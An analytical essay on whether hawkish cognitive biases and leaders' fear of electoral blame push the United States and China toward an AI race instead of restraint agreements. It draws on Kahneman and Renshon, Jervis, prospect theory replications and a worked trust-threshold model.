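# Hawkish biases and blame asymmetry in leaders' choices about AI competition

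## The two ways to misjudge a rival, and the claim about blame

Hawkish bias and blame asymmetry are two proposed reasons why a national leader might race a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) when an agreement would have served the country better. For example, a rival government might propose to an American president that neither country train an AI model above a certain size for two years. The president's intelligence agencies do not know whether the rival intends to keep the limit, or whether they would detect a larger model trained in secret. The president can either accept the limit or refuse it and race, and the rival would either comply with an agreement or cheat.

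| | The rival would comply | The rival would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **The president cooperates** | Both countries hold back | Misplaced trust: the rival pulls ahead in secret |
| **The president races** | Misplaced suspicion: a race that neither side needed | Both countries race, and the suspicion was correct |

Misplaced trust means cooperating with a rival that then cheats, and misplaced suspicion means racing a rival that would have kept to an agreement. A president who trusted a cheat will probably find out, for instance when the rival unveils a model it could not have built within the limit. But a president who suspected wrongly may never find out, because once the United States races, a rival that would have complied has good reason to race too. The two lower cells of the table then look the same from the outside.

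Officials do not always consider all four cells. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) reprints the reasoning from an early example, a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, considered what would happen if only Britain built a line to Seistan, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded that building was better on balance. He did not mention that both might choose not to build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

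How bad each error is depends on how a country ranks the outcomes. In the notation here, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting (here, racing), with one's own move first. Jervis uses two standard games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any one of them can desert to chase a rabbit. The order of preference, from best to worst, is CC, DC, DD, CD. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to exploit the other, so the order is DC, CC, DD, CD. Misplaced trust leads to CD, the worst outcome in both games. Misplaced suspicion leads to DC until the rival responds, and then to DD, which is worse than mutual restraint in both games. If mutual racing is so dangerous that DD is the worst outcome for everyone, the game becomes Chicken, and even a country that expects the other to defect does better to cooperate. Someone who thinks an unrestrained AI race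 would probably end in catastrophe for both countries is implicitly using this ranking.

Jervis holds that fear of exploitation by the other side (CD) drives states apart more than anything else, and that this fear is weaker in states that can survive a betrayal. In his example, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People now disagree about AI in much the same terms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, describes the alarmed view that whoever first builds a system as capable as an average person will use it to improve itself, will soon have something far more intelligent, and will gain a decisive advantage over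 every other country. Graylin thinks this is false, because real breakthroughs need experiments and access to the world, and those take time. If he is right, the United States would lose some ground through misplaced trust, but little more. But his argument is about speed, and a rival that cheated for two years would have had time for many experiments.

In practice the rival is China, and in December 2026 the United States leads it by a margin that depends on the measure. Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap in performance at around 3 percent. These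 figures need not conflict, since a lag of some months can amount to a few points on a test. An AI restraint agreement, meaning a deal between rivals to limit, slow or jointly test advanced AI, could take several forms. The most modest is an incident channel, a hotline on which one government can tell the other that an attack came from criminals or terrorists. The two countries could also test models together for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Limits on military use have a small precedent in the November 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* recounts. A mutual pause in training would go furthest and would depend most on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is complying. So far the two governments have only agreed,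 in May 2026, to open an official dialogue on AI, as *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes.

### Hawks, doves and the security dilemma

The president in the example will hear conflicting advice from hawks and doves. Hawks favour coercion and doubt a rival's offers, while doves favour cooperation and compromise. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) uses much the same definitions to classify leaders, and they apply equally well to advisers. Either can be right in a given case, and in 1930s Europe the hawks had the stronger case.

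A hawk, then, need not be biased. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, make a narrower claim. They list common errors of judgment and contend that, when a leader listens to a hawk and a dove, these errors will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. A hawkish bias is thus a predictable error of judgment that makes hawkish advice more persuasive than a hypothetical objective observer, someone knowledgeable but uninvolved, would find it. They concede that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any particular decision, but they say some suspicion is justified.

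States can also end up in a needless race without making this kind of error. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for situations where the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

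The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. During the Senate's hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Leaders who reason this way take a rival's objection to their arms as proof of bad intentions and overlook the possibility that the rival is simply frightened. They can misread an offer of restraint in the same way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

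Leaders who are alert to the security dilemma can trust an aggressive rival too much. British leaders between the wars believed that misunderstanding had helped to cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as the insecure leader of a country with limited grievances. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only to keep what it had, but Hitler's Germany wanted more. He also thinks France's demands for far more security in the 1920s may have caused needless hostility. The interwar years therefore offer a clear example of misplaced trust and a possible example of misplaced suspicion, and it may be significant that only the first is widely known.

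### The claim about blame

Hawkish bias affects what a leader believes about the rival. The claim about blame is about how a leader expects voters to react, so it can hold even when the leader judges the rival correctly. A president might think China would quite likely keep to a limit but still refuse to agree to one, expecting that a Chinese betrayal would end the president's political career while an unnecessary race would not.

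Blame asymmetry is the claim that a leader loses more politically from misplaced trust than from misplaced suspicion. It explains AI strategy only if leaders expect more blame for misplaced trust, act on that expectation, and as a result race more than the stakes warrant. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The most direct evidence of what leaders expect would be their own words, preferably private ones from diaries, minutes of meetings or interviews after they have left office. Voters' behavior is less direct evidence, though politicians presumably have some idea of what voters punish. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) studied leaders' time in office between 1950 and 1990 and found strong evidence that voters punished those who offered a rival cooperation it did not return. He compared them with leaders who took a harder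 line, whether or not their countries needed one. A full test would also need leaders whom the public knew to have raced a harmless rival, and these must be rare because that mistake seldom comes to light.

The evidence on whether leaders expect to be blamed for cooperating with a rival on AI is thin and mixed. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reported that people who favour cooperation between the United States and China "must tread lightly for fear of political blowback", but its example was the organisers of an academic conference, who do not stand for election. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, writes in the Brookings collection that President Trump does not seem to worry that people will call him "weak on China". One president's attitude does not refute a claim about leaders in general, but it does suggest that the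 blame leaders expect varies a good deal from one to another.

That variation helps test whether leaders act on the expectation. If they do, their choices should change as their exposure to blame changes. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before seeking talks with a rival, as the claim predicts. Another test is to compare leaders who face voters with leaders who do not. Goldfien argues that a dove has room to make bold offers where electoral accountability, the power of voters to reward or remove a leader, is low, as it was for Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union. By the same logic, fear of voters should push American leaders towards racing more than it pushes Chinese leaders. Some other motive would then have to explain why Chinese leaders race.

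American leaders may also have motives other than fear of blame, and a good test would have to separate them. Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, describes talk of an AI arms race with China as routine in Congress. Members might talk this way because they fear being called soft, because they believe it, or because companies have persuaded them. Hass writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often invokes the race when he wants an incentive or an exemption from regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is mainly about the industry's part in spreading the idea. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had just watched Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say that they would like to slow down but could not, since China would not. He said this reasoning was wrong because China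 already regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei answers to voters, so fear of electoral blame cannot be the argument's only source. The most convincing evidence for the blame claim would be a case in which a leader privately judged that the rival would probably comply, saw a net benefit in the deal, and turned it down for fear of the political consequences.

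Even a case like that would not show whether leaders in general race more than the stakes warrant. Answering that question requires an estimate, independent of electoral politics, of how much harm a cheating rival could do, how likely it is to cheat, and the downsides of the race itself. If wrongly trusting a rival over AI would hurt the country much more than wrongly suspecting one, voters who punished misplaced trust more severely would be giving the president roughly the right incentive, and a strong tilt towards racing would not be a mistake. To show that leaders race too much, one would have to find them refusing deals that an observer with the same information and no election to fight would accept. The result of a single decision is poor evidence of this, because a president can accept a limit at good odds and still have the rival cheat, or refuse it at the same odds and see nothing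 go visibly wrong.

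## Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases that favour hawks

A president who receives an offer of restraint has to estimate how likely the rival is to comply and how much a betrayal would hurt. The idea that hawkish biases distort such estimates came from Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, then a doctoral student in government at Harvard. In *Why Hawks Win*, a short 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, they wrote that they had listed the biases psychologists had uncovered in 40 years and were startled that every one favoured hawks. Their 2009 chapter described seven biases and the experiments behind them, and softened the claim to "almost without exception". When they restated the argument in 2017, they could also cite experiments on members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and on political and military leaders, whereas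 much of the older evidence came from classrooms.

Kahneman and Renshon use "hawkish" for a tendency toward suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and toward a lack of cooperation and trust when the two sides try to settle it. Because the word describes a tendency rather than a type of person, a lifelong dove can make a hawkish error. An error counts as a bias if people make it more often in one direction than in the other. Drivers, for example, overrate their own skill more often than they underrate it, which is easy to show because they cannot nearly all be better than the typical driver. Nobody can check a president's suspicion of China that way, so Kahneman and Renshon rely on the judgment of their hypothetical observer and use historians in that role. This is a weak test, since two well-informed outsiders may disagree about a rival's intentions, and historians know how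 the conflict ended.

None of the experiments concerned AI, and most did not concern conflict at all. Anything they suggest about an AI race is inference.

### Misjudging oneself and the rival

People tend to think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect better luck than their peers, errors that psychologists call positive illusions. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. In another study, founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, when it was actually about a third. Dominic Johnson and colleagues used a war game to look for a link between these illusions and conflict. Players ranked themselves against the others beforehand, and in each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Those who attacked without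 provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves, though the effect was statistically significant only for men.

Wars usually start when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. An AI race could start the same way. If American and Chinese officials each gave their own country a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one estimate would be too high, and neither group would see much reason to accept a limit. Unrealistic optimism may be weaker in some cultures. One study that Kahneman and Renshon cite found much less of it among Japanese than among Canadians.

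The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining what other people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers believed. They told some participants that the writers had chosen their side, and others that the side had been assigned. Participants took even the assigned essays as evidence of the writers' views.

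When people dislike a rival, they make the fundamental attribution error only about its bad behaviour. Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to circumstances. The hawk then seems right whatever the rival does. Someone reasoning this way about AI would take a new Chinese data centre as proof of ambition, and a Chinese offer of joint testing as a sign that Beijing had fallen behind and needed time.

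Knowing about the error does not seem to help much. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon said that one attempt to make people aware of it had made it worse, although a warning about overconfidence did improve negotiators' performance in a simulation. The evidence is mixed on whether careful thought helps. Roderick Kramer found that people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. But *Shooting From the Hip*, a later paper that builds on the idea of hawkish biases, argues that threats to deter a rival come from gut feeling and that deliberation makes people more willing to consider negotiation. The effect of deliberation may depend on whether people dwell on a rival's possible schemes or compare policies.

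People also overestimate how well others can read their thoughts, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Players in a truth-telling game thought their lies were more obvious than they were, and negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. A government with peaceful intentions will then do too little to reassure its rival. Dean Acheson, who had expected only guilty nations to worry about NATO, made this mistake again in the Korean War. As American and other United Nations troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, he was convinced that Chinese leaders could not possibly doubt the force's peaceful intentions. China, which had already warned that it would intervene, sent almost 800,000 troops. American officials who plan no attack with advanced AI might likewise assume that Beijing knows this.

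### Loss aversion and the price of a concession

Kahneman's best-known work is prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that he published with Amos Tversky in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that they give more weight to losses than to gains, which is called loss aversion. Researchers measure loss aversion with λ (lambda), the weight a person gives to a loss relative to a gain of the same size. Someone with a λ of 1 treats the two alike. Someone with a λ of 2 will accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain is more than $200. Most people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, so their λ would be at least 2.

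Loss aversion may also affect how people value things they own. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the people in a classroom and asked them the lowest price at which they would sell. The others named the sum of money that would be as good to them as getting a mug. Everyone faced the same choice, to go home with a mug or with money. But the owners, for whom parting with the mug was a loss, valued it at $7.12, while the others valued it at $3.50.

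In arms negotiations each side sees its own cuts as losses and the rival's cuts as gains. Kahneman and Renshon call the result concession aversion. In his Harvard Magazine interview Renshon said a loss weighs around 2.5 times as much as a gain and gave the example of two countries that each scrap 100 missiles. To either government, giving up its own 100 would feel as bad as a gain of 250 would feel good, so an equal cut would seem unfair to both. Unequal cuts would not solve the problem, because the first country would want the second to scrap 250 missiles for its 100, and the second would then want 625 in return. If missiles were all that mattered, no ratio of cuts would satisfy both sides as long as losses weighed more than gains. Governments do sign such treaties, so the money they save or the lower risk of war must sometimes make up the difference.

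The effect also has exceptions. People show no such attachment to goods they hold to trade, and experienced traders of sports memorabilia show little attachment even to their own possessions. A government should therefore find it easier to give up a weapon it built as a bargaining chip. By extension, governments should find it easier to agree to limit AI models that nobody has trained yet than to scrap systems already in use. But if American leaders think of their lead over China as something they already own, even a limit on future models may feel like a loss.

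A change in who leads could make matters worse. People get used to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly. When one country captures another's territory, the winner soon regards the land as its own while the loser still thinks of it as stolen, so both will take risks to avoid a loss. If China overtook the United States in AI, Chinese leaders might quickly see the lead as theirs, while American leaders might still see it as America's.

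Leaders are also reluctant to make concessions because they imagine how much they would regret a choice that turned out badly. Kahneman and Renshon think that being betrayed by an opponent one has trusted causes especially severe regret. Game theorists call this outcome, CD in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the "sucker's payoff". People seldom discover that a race was needless, so anticipated regret should discourage misplaced trust more than misplaced suspicion. Regret also doesn't depend on voters, so it could help explain why Chinese leaders race, which fear of an election cannot explain.

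### Gambling against a sure loss

Most people would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. In the 2007 article's version, the sure loss is $890, and most people still prefer the gamble even though it is $10 worse on average. One reason is that losing $1,000 does not feel much worse than losing $900. Another is that people give extra weight to certainty, which is why someone playing Russian roulette would pay more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three.

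Kahneman and Renshon expect this taste for risk to prolong wars, since the losing side will prefer a slim chance of avoiding defeat to the certainty of it. Leaders also have reason to fight on because defeat may end their careers whether it comes now or later. A government that thought it was losing an AI race might similarly skip safety tests in the hope of catching up.

The preference reverses for gains. A large majority prefers $850 for certain to a 90 percent chance of $1,000. If American leaders saw an agreement as a way to lock in a lead, this preference would make them more willing to sign. The theory therefore favours hawks only when leaders see the agreement as a loss, and advisers can often describe the same agreement as either a loss or a gain.

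### Pseudo-certainty and "if they break out first, we lose"

Pseudo-certainty is the tendency to treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if something else happens first. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game. In the first stage, players have a 75 percent chance of being eliminated with nothing. Before the game starts, they must choose whether they will receive $30 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $45 if they get through. In this game, 74 percent chose the $30. When the researchers offered the same odds in one step, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, only 42 percent chose the $30. People playing the two-stage game apparently ignored the first stage and saw the $30 as guaranteed.

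Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over the Sinai, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967. Israeli hawks argued, correctly, that the territory would be a great advantage in another war. But the chance of defeat is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the hawks didn't consider whether returning the Sinai would make war less likely. Israel did return the land, and Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace that followed strongly suggest the hawks were wrong. The hawks might still have been right about the odds, though, and the same chapter warns against judging decisions with hindsight.

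A hawk on AI might say, "If they break out first, we lose." Here a breakout means that the rival gains a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Suppose that racing would leave the United States better prepared for a Chinese breakout, and that an agreement would make one less likely. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | Chance that China breaks out first | Chance of losing if it does | Overall chance of losing this way |
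|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Agreement** | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

The overall risk is lower with the agreement, though someone who looked only at the middle column would choose to race, since 50 percent is better than 90. The hawk would be right if cheating were easy and the chance of a breakout under the agreement were above about 22 percent, because the agreement would then be riskier than racing. A full comparison would also include America's own chance of winning and the dangers of the race itself. If the slogan is literally true, a breakout always means defeat and every figure in the middle column becomes 100 percent. The better policy is then whichever makes a breakout less likely, and the slogan gives no information about that.

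Kahneman and Renshon point out that when a hawk says war is certain, a dove sounds weak replying that it is not inevitable and that preparing for it may bring it closer. A dove in the AI debate has the same problem and must ask a president to think about probabilities that nobody knows.

### Offers that lose value because a rival makes them

Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, also thought a plan from their own,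 dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for the adversary.

If this carries over to AI, American officials would like a limit on model size less if Beijing proposed it than if Washington proposed the same text, and the reverse would be true of Chinese officials. Some of that caution is sensible, because a rival may have drafted the terms to suit itself. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary, and claim only that people overdo it.

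### Whether the list really favours hawks

Kahneman and Renshon do not think psychology can provide a theory of war or predict what a given leader will do. They compare the biases they list to the patterns that a specialist learns to look for in tissue under a microscope, which help the specialist notice something but do not prove it. They have "no deep reason" for the hawkish pattern and do not claim that it holds without exception. In their 2007 article, they also say that it is reasonable to demand much better than even odds before trusting a dangerous adversary, and that the biases make leaders more hawkish than this prudence alone would.

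Matthew Continetti, a conservative journalist, objected that doves make the same errors. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* recounts his argument that doves take a rival's docility at face value just as hawks take its hostility. Research on attribution partly supports him. People credit the good deeds of someone they like to that person's character, so a leader who has come to trust a rival will read too much into its friendly gestures. The error strengthens whatever opinion the leader already has, so it helps hawks mainly where suspicion already exists. Such suspicion is probably usual between the United States and China, but the British leaders who misjudged Hitler did not start out with it.

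Wishful thinking can favour doves as well. Kahneman and Renshon cite evidence that people's forecasts track what they would like to happen, and they concede that leaders can be too optimistic about a negotiated settlement. A president who badly wanted an AI agreement might overrate China's willingness to keep it. Attachment to the status quo could also favour doves once an agreement limits AI development. Before then it makes concessions painful, but afterwards abandoning that limit could feel like a loss.

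It is hard to know how much weight the pattern deserves, because Kahneman and Renshon say they noticed it by chance while drawing up a list of biases, and they give no rule for deciding which biases belonged on the list. The seven biases are also not independent. Loss aversion, risk seeking in losses and pseudo-certainty all come from Kahneman's work with Tversky, so if that work were wrong, all three would be in doubt.

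The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in a letter to Foreign Policy, which he reprints in *Disagreement Case Study*. He argued that most biases evolved because they were useful and that nations may be better off with them. He had suggested in *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that overconfidence is a credible signal of ability. Kahneman and Renshon replied that a level of aggression suited to prehistoric bands of fewer than 100 people need not suit an age of nuclear weapons. But Hanson had claimed only that nobody knew whether that level was too high or too low for the modern world, not that it was perfect.

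Hanson's objection concerns whether the bias does harm, not whether it exists, since a belief can be useful and still be false. He also gave some weight to a suggestion by another economist, Bryan Caplan, that hawkish talk benefits speakers by making them seem loyal but doesn't benefit the group. If Caplan is right, leaders could gain from hawkishness while their countries lose, much as the claim about blame implies.

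### How well the effects replicate

Researchers still disagree about how strong loss aversion is. Brown and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955, meaning a loss counted about twice as much as an equal gain. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, lists two lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data, looking at bets with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order, and found 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1. In the missile example, a country with a λ of 1.955 would want its rival to scrap about 196 missiles in return for giving up 100 of its own. With a λ of 1.07 it would want 107, so concession aversion would hardly matter.

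Part of the disagreement is about stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes five studies with 2,001 participants in which Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts. Ert and Erev, in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list six features of experiments that tend to produce the effect, including high stakes and a safe option that people see as the status quo. An AI agreement would involve high stakes, but the alternative to signing may be a race, which is not a safe option.

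People also vary widely in how loss averse they are. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 Americans in three representative samples and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept bets with a possible loss even when the odds were unfavourable on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90 percent of people were loss averse. In the new surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so presidents and their advisers may be more prone to it than voters are.

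The mug experiment has other possible explanations. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, argues that inertia, among other things, could explain both why owners value their possessions so highly and why people are attached to the status quo. Inertia would slow a new agreement too, but it would also slow a government that wanted to start a race.

The rest of prospect theory has held up unevenly. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the average patterns matched the theory, though the results depended on how researchers measured them. *Decision paradoxes motivating prospect theory* repeated the original choice problems and looked for nine paradoxes, but more than half the participants showed three or fewer. The switch from caution about gains to gambling over losses did not fully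 replicate at any level of numerical skill. Only people who were good with numbers gave extra weight to certainty and ignored a stage that two options shared, which is the habit behind pseudo-certainty. The others seemed to choose the option with the smallest chance of the worst result. A leader who did the same would refuse an AI agreement if betrayal looked like the worst result, but might well sign it if an unrestrained race looked worse.

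## When suspicion of a rival is reasonable and when it is a bias

A president who rejects a limit on AI that China would probably have kept may still be acting reasonably. If a betrayal would do far more damage than a race, even a modest chance of betrayal may justify refusing. Kahneman and Renshon concede that a deliberate hawkish tilt can be prudent, and object only to suspicion beyond that. Distinguishing prudence from bias therefore requires some idea of how much suspicion the stakes justify.

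### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability that the rival would comply. Let C be the harm of misplaced trust, meaning how much worse off the country is than if it had raced the cheat. Let B be the harm of misplaced suspicion, meaning how much worse off it is than if it had cooperated with a rival that would have complied. Cooperating is the wrong choice with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p)C. Racing is the wrong choice with probability p, so its expected harm is pB. Cooperating is better when

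(1 − p)C < pB,

which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C).

The trust threshold, C/(B + C), is the probability of compliance above which cooperating is the better choice. C is the harm from cooperating with a rival that doesn't comply, and B is the harm from racing against one that would have complied. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If C is 60 and B is 40, it is 60 percent. A president who thought China 55 percent likely to comply would then be right to race, even though the race would probably be needless.

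The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If misplaced trust is twice as harmful as misplaced suspicion, the threshold is about 0.67, and if it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.90. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) derives an equivalent formula for decisions in general and points out that changes in the ratio move the threshold most when the harms are nearly equal. Going from equal harms to a ratio of two raises the threshold by 17 percentage points, while going from nine to ten raises it by less than one.

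The formula also means that a long record of needless races doesn't prove bad judgment, because someone can be wrong most of the time without being biased. Suppose the threshold for accepting an offer is 0.95 and a president correctly believes that nine in ten offers of this kind are sincere. The president should refuse them all, and nine in ten of those refusals will start a needless race.

### What blame adds

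Now suppose the president also cares about blame. Voters would inflict 90 units of it for misplaced trust and 10 for misplaced suspicion, and the president gives a unit of blame the same weight as a unit of harm to the country. These numbers are invented, like the others. With C at 60 and B at 40, the president's own threshold is

(60 + 90)/(60 + 90 + 40 + 10) = 150/200 = 0.75.

When p is between 0.60 and 0.75, the president races even though the country would be better off cooperating. If p is 0.70, for example, the country's expected harm is 18 from cooperating and 28 from racing. Once the president adds in blame, the totals become 45 for cooperating and 35 for racing, so the president races.

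Outside that range, fear of voters' blame does not change a leader's choice. A president who thinks China is 50 percent likely to comply will race anyway, and one who thinks it is 80 percent likely will cooperate anyway, so a leader can fear blame and still do what is best for the country.

The same blame has the opposite effect if C is 95 and B is 5:

| C | B | Country's threshold | President's threshold | Effect of blame |
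|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | President is too suspicious |
| 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.925 | President is slightly too trusting |

If the president cared only about blame, a 90 to 10 split between the two errors would give a threshold of 0.90. If the president also cares about the harms, blame moves the threshold towards 0.90, whether the harms alone would put it higher or lower. Blame distorts policy only when its ratio differs from the ratio of the harms. If voters punished the two errors in a ratio of 60 to 40, and the harms had the same ratio, the president would have the right threshold however much he or she cared about re-election.

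### Races that nobody learns were needless

Voters may care about needless races even if a president should expect only 10 units of blame for one. Perhaps they would inflict 50 units if they knew the race was needless, but there is only a 20 percent chance that they will find out, so the expected blame is 50 × 0.2 = 10. A state that races seldom learns what its rival would have done under an agreement, which is the problem of the missing counterfactual. Betrayal always comes to light in this example, so its 90 units need no discount.

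If voters always discovered needless races, the president's threshold would be 150/240, or 0.625, close to the country's 0.60. So most of the distortion in the example comes from needless races that voters never discover, and little comes from any special anger at leaders who trust a rival. The discount can also apply to betrayals, since a rival might train a large model in secret and never reveal it. If half of all betrayals stayed hidden, the expected blame for misplaced trust would be 45, and the president's threshold would be about 0.68.

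Missing feedback can distort beliefs as well as blame. The psychologists Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in *Why So Cynical?* by showing people short videos of strangers and asking whether they would trust each one in an economic game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when they were paid to be accurate. Some participants learned how a stranger had behaved only if they had trusted that stranger, as is usual in everyday life. Others learned this whether or not they had trusted the stranger, and they became less cynical than those who got one-sided feedback or none.

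A government has spies, satellites and a history of past dealings, so it knows more about its rival than those participants knew about a stranger in a video. But it may get worse feedback on whether its distrust is justified, because its decision to race can provoke the rival into racing, whereas a participant's distrust did not make the stranger less trustworthy.

### False alarms

*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) offers a general account of when it makes sense to err in one direction. A person judging under uncertainty cannot minimise false alarms and misses at the same time, because reducing one increases the other. Engineers, for example, make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. Haselton and Buss argue that natural selection shaped human judgment in a similar way.

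Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found the same reasoning in fields from animal behaviour to theology. In international relations, for example, Tetlock argued in 1998 that a state makes a better error if it overestimates its rivals' aggression and arms in response than if it assumes they are benign and risks exploitation or attack. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* recounts a suggestion that excessive distrust between individuals may have the same origin.

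Unlike a fire, a rival can react to a false alarm. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most work on the theory considers people who decide alone, and that when two parties each favour the error that is safer for them, their biases may grow in response to each other. They also warn that people can misjudge which error is worse, and that a bias that suited the distant past may do harm now. The theory may explain why people are suspicious, but it does not establish whether their suspicion is appropriate in a negotiation over AI.

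McKay and Efferson make a more basic criticism, that the theory's supporters often fail to distinguish a bias in behaviour from a bias in belief. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, that justifies only a bias in behaviour. Someone who knows that fires are rare can still buy a sensitive alarm. Distorted beliefs are useful only if something prevents accurate ones, for example if the brain circuits needed to form accurate beliefs would take too much energy. A president with intelligence agencies and time to consult them has less excuse for distorted beliefs than an animal listening for predators.

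The distinction explains how a bias can add to caution that is already sufficient. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60. A president who lowers the estimate to 0.55 because a betrayal would be terrible will race. That is a mistake, because the threshold already accounts for how terrible a betrayal would be, so the president has counted the stakes twice. Kahneman and Renshon presumably object to this kind of excess.

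### Intentions that nobody can know

Realists defend suspicion without appealing to psychology. They hold that states must look after themselves because no higher authority will protect them. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can never be confident that their rivals are peaceful. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. A state's broader goals are also hard to determine. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. Even knowing that a state wants only security wouldn't show that it is peaceful, because it may decide to get that security by eliminating its rivals.

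Rosato thinks behaviour is no better a guide. Aggressive states have reason to appear friendly, and peaceful ones may act tough to deter attack. States might signal good intentions by buying only defensive weapons, but at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not work out which weapons were defensive. Even a state that read its rival correctly today would not know what the rival's next leader might want. Rosato concludes that if China's rise continues, intense competition with the United States is virtually inevitable. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he argues that states were acutely uncertain about each other even in periods remembered for mutual trust, such as the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906.

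But uncertainty alone is not enough reason for a leader to race. A president who knew nothing about China's intentions might put p at 0.50. That is below the threshold of 0.60 when C is 60 and B is 40, but if the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be 0.40 and the president should cooperate. Rosato's conclusion therefore depends on misplaced trust being the worse error. His point about future leaders is also a weaker objection to a two-year limit on training than to a permanent one.

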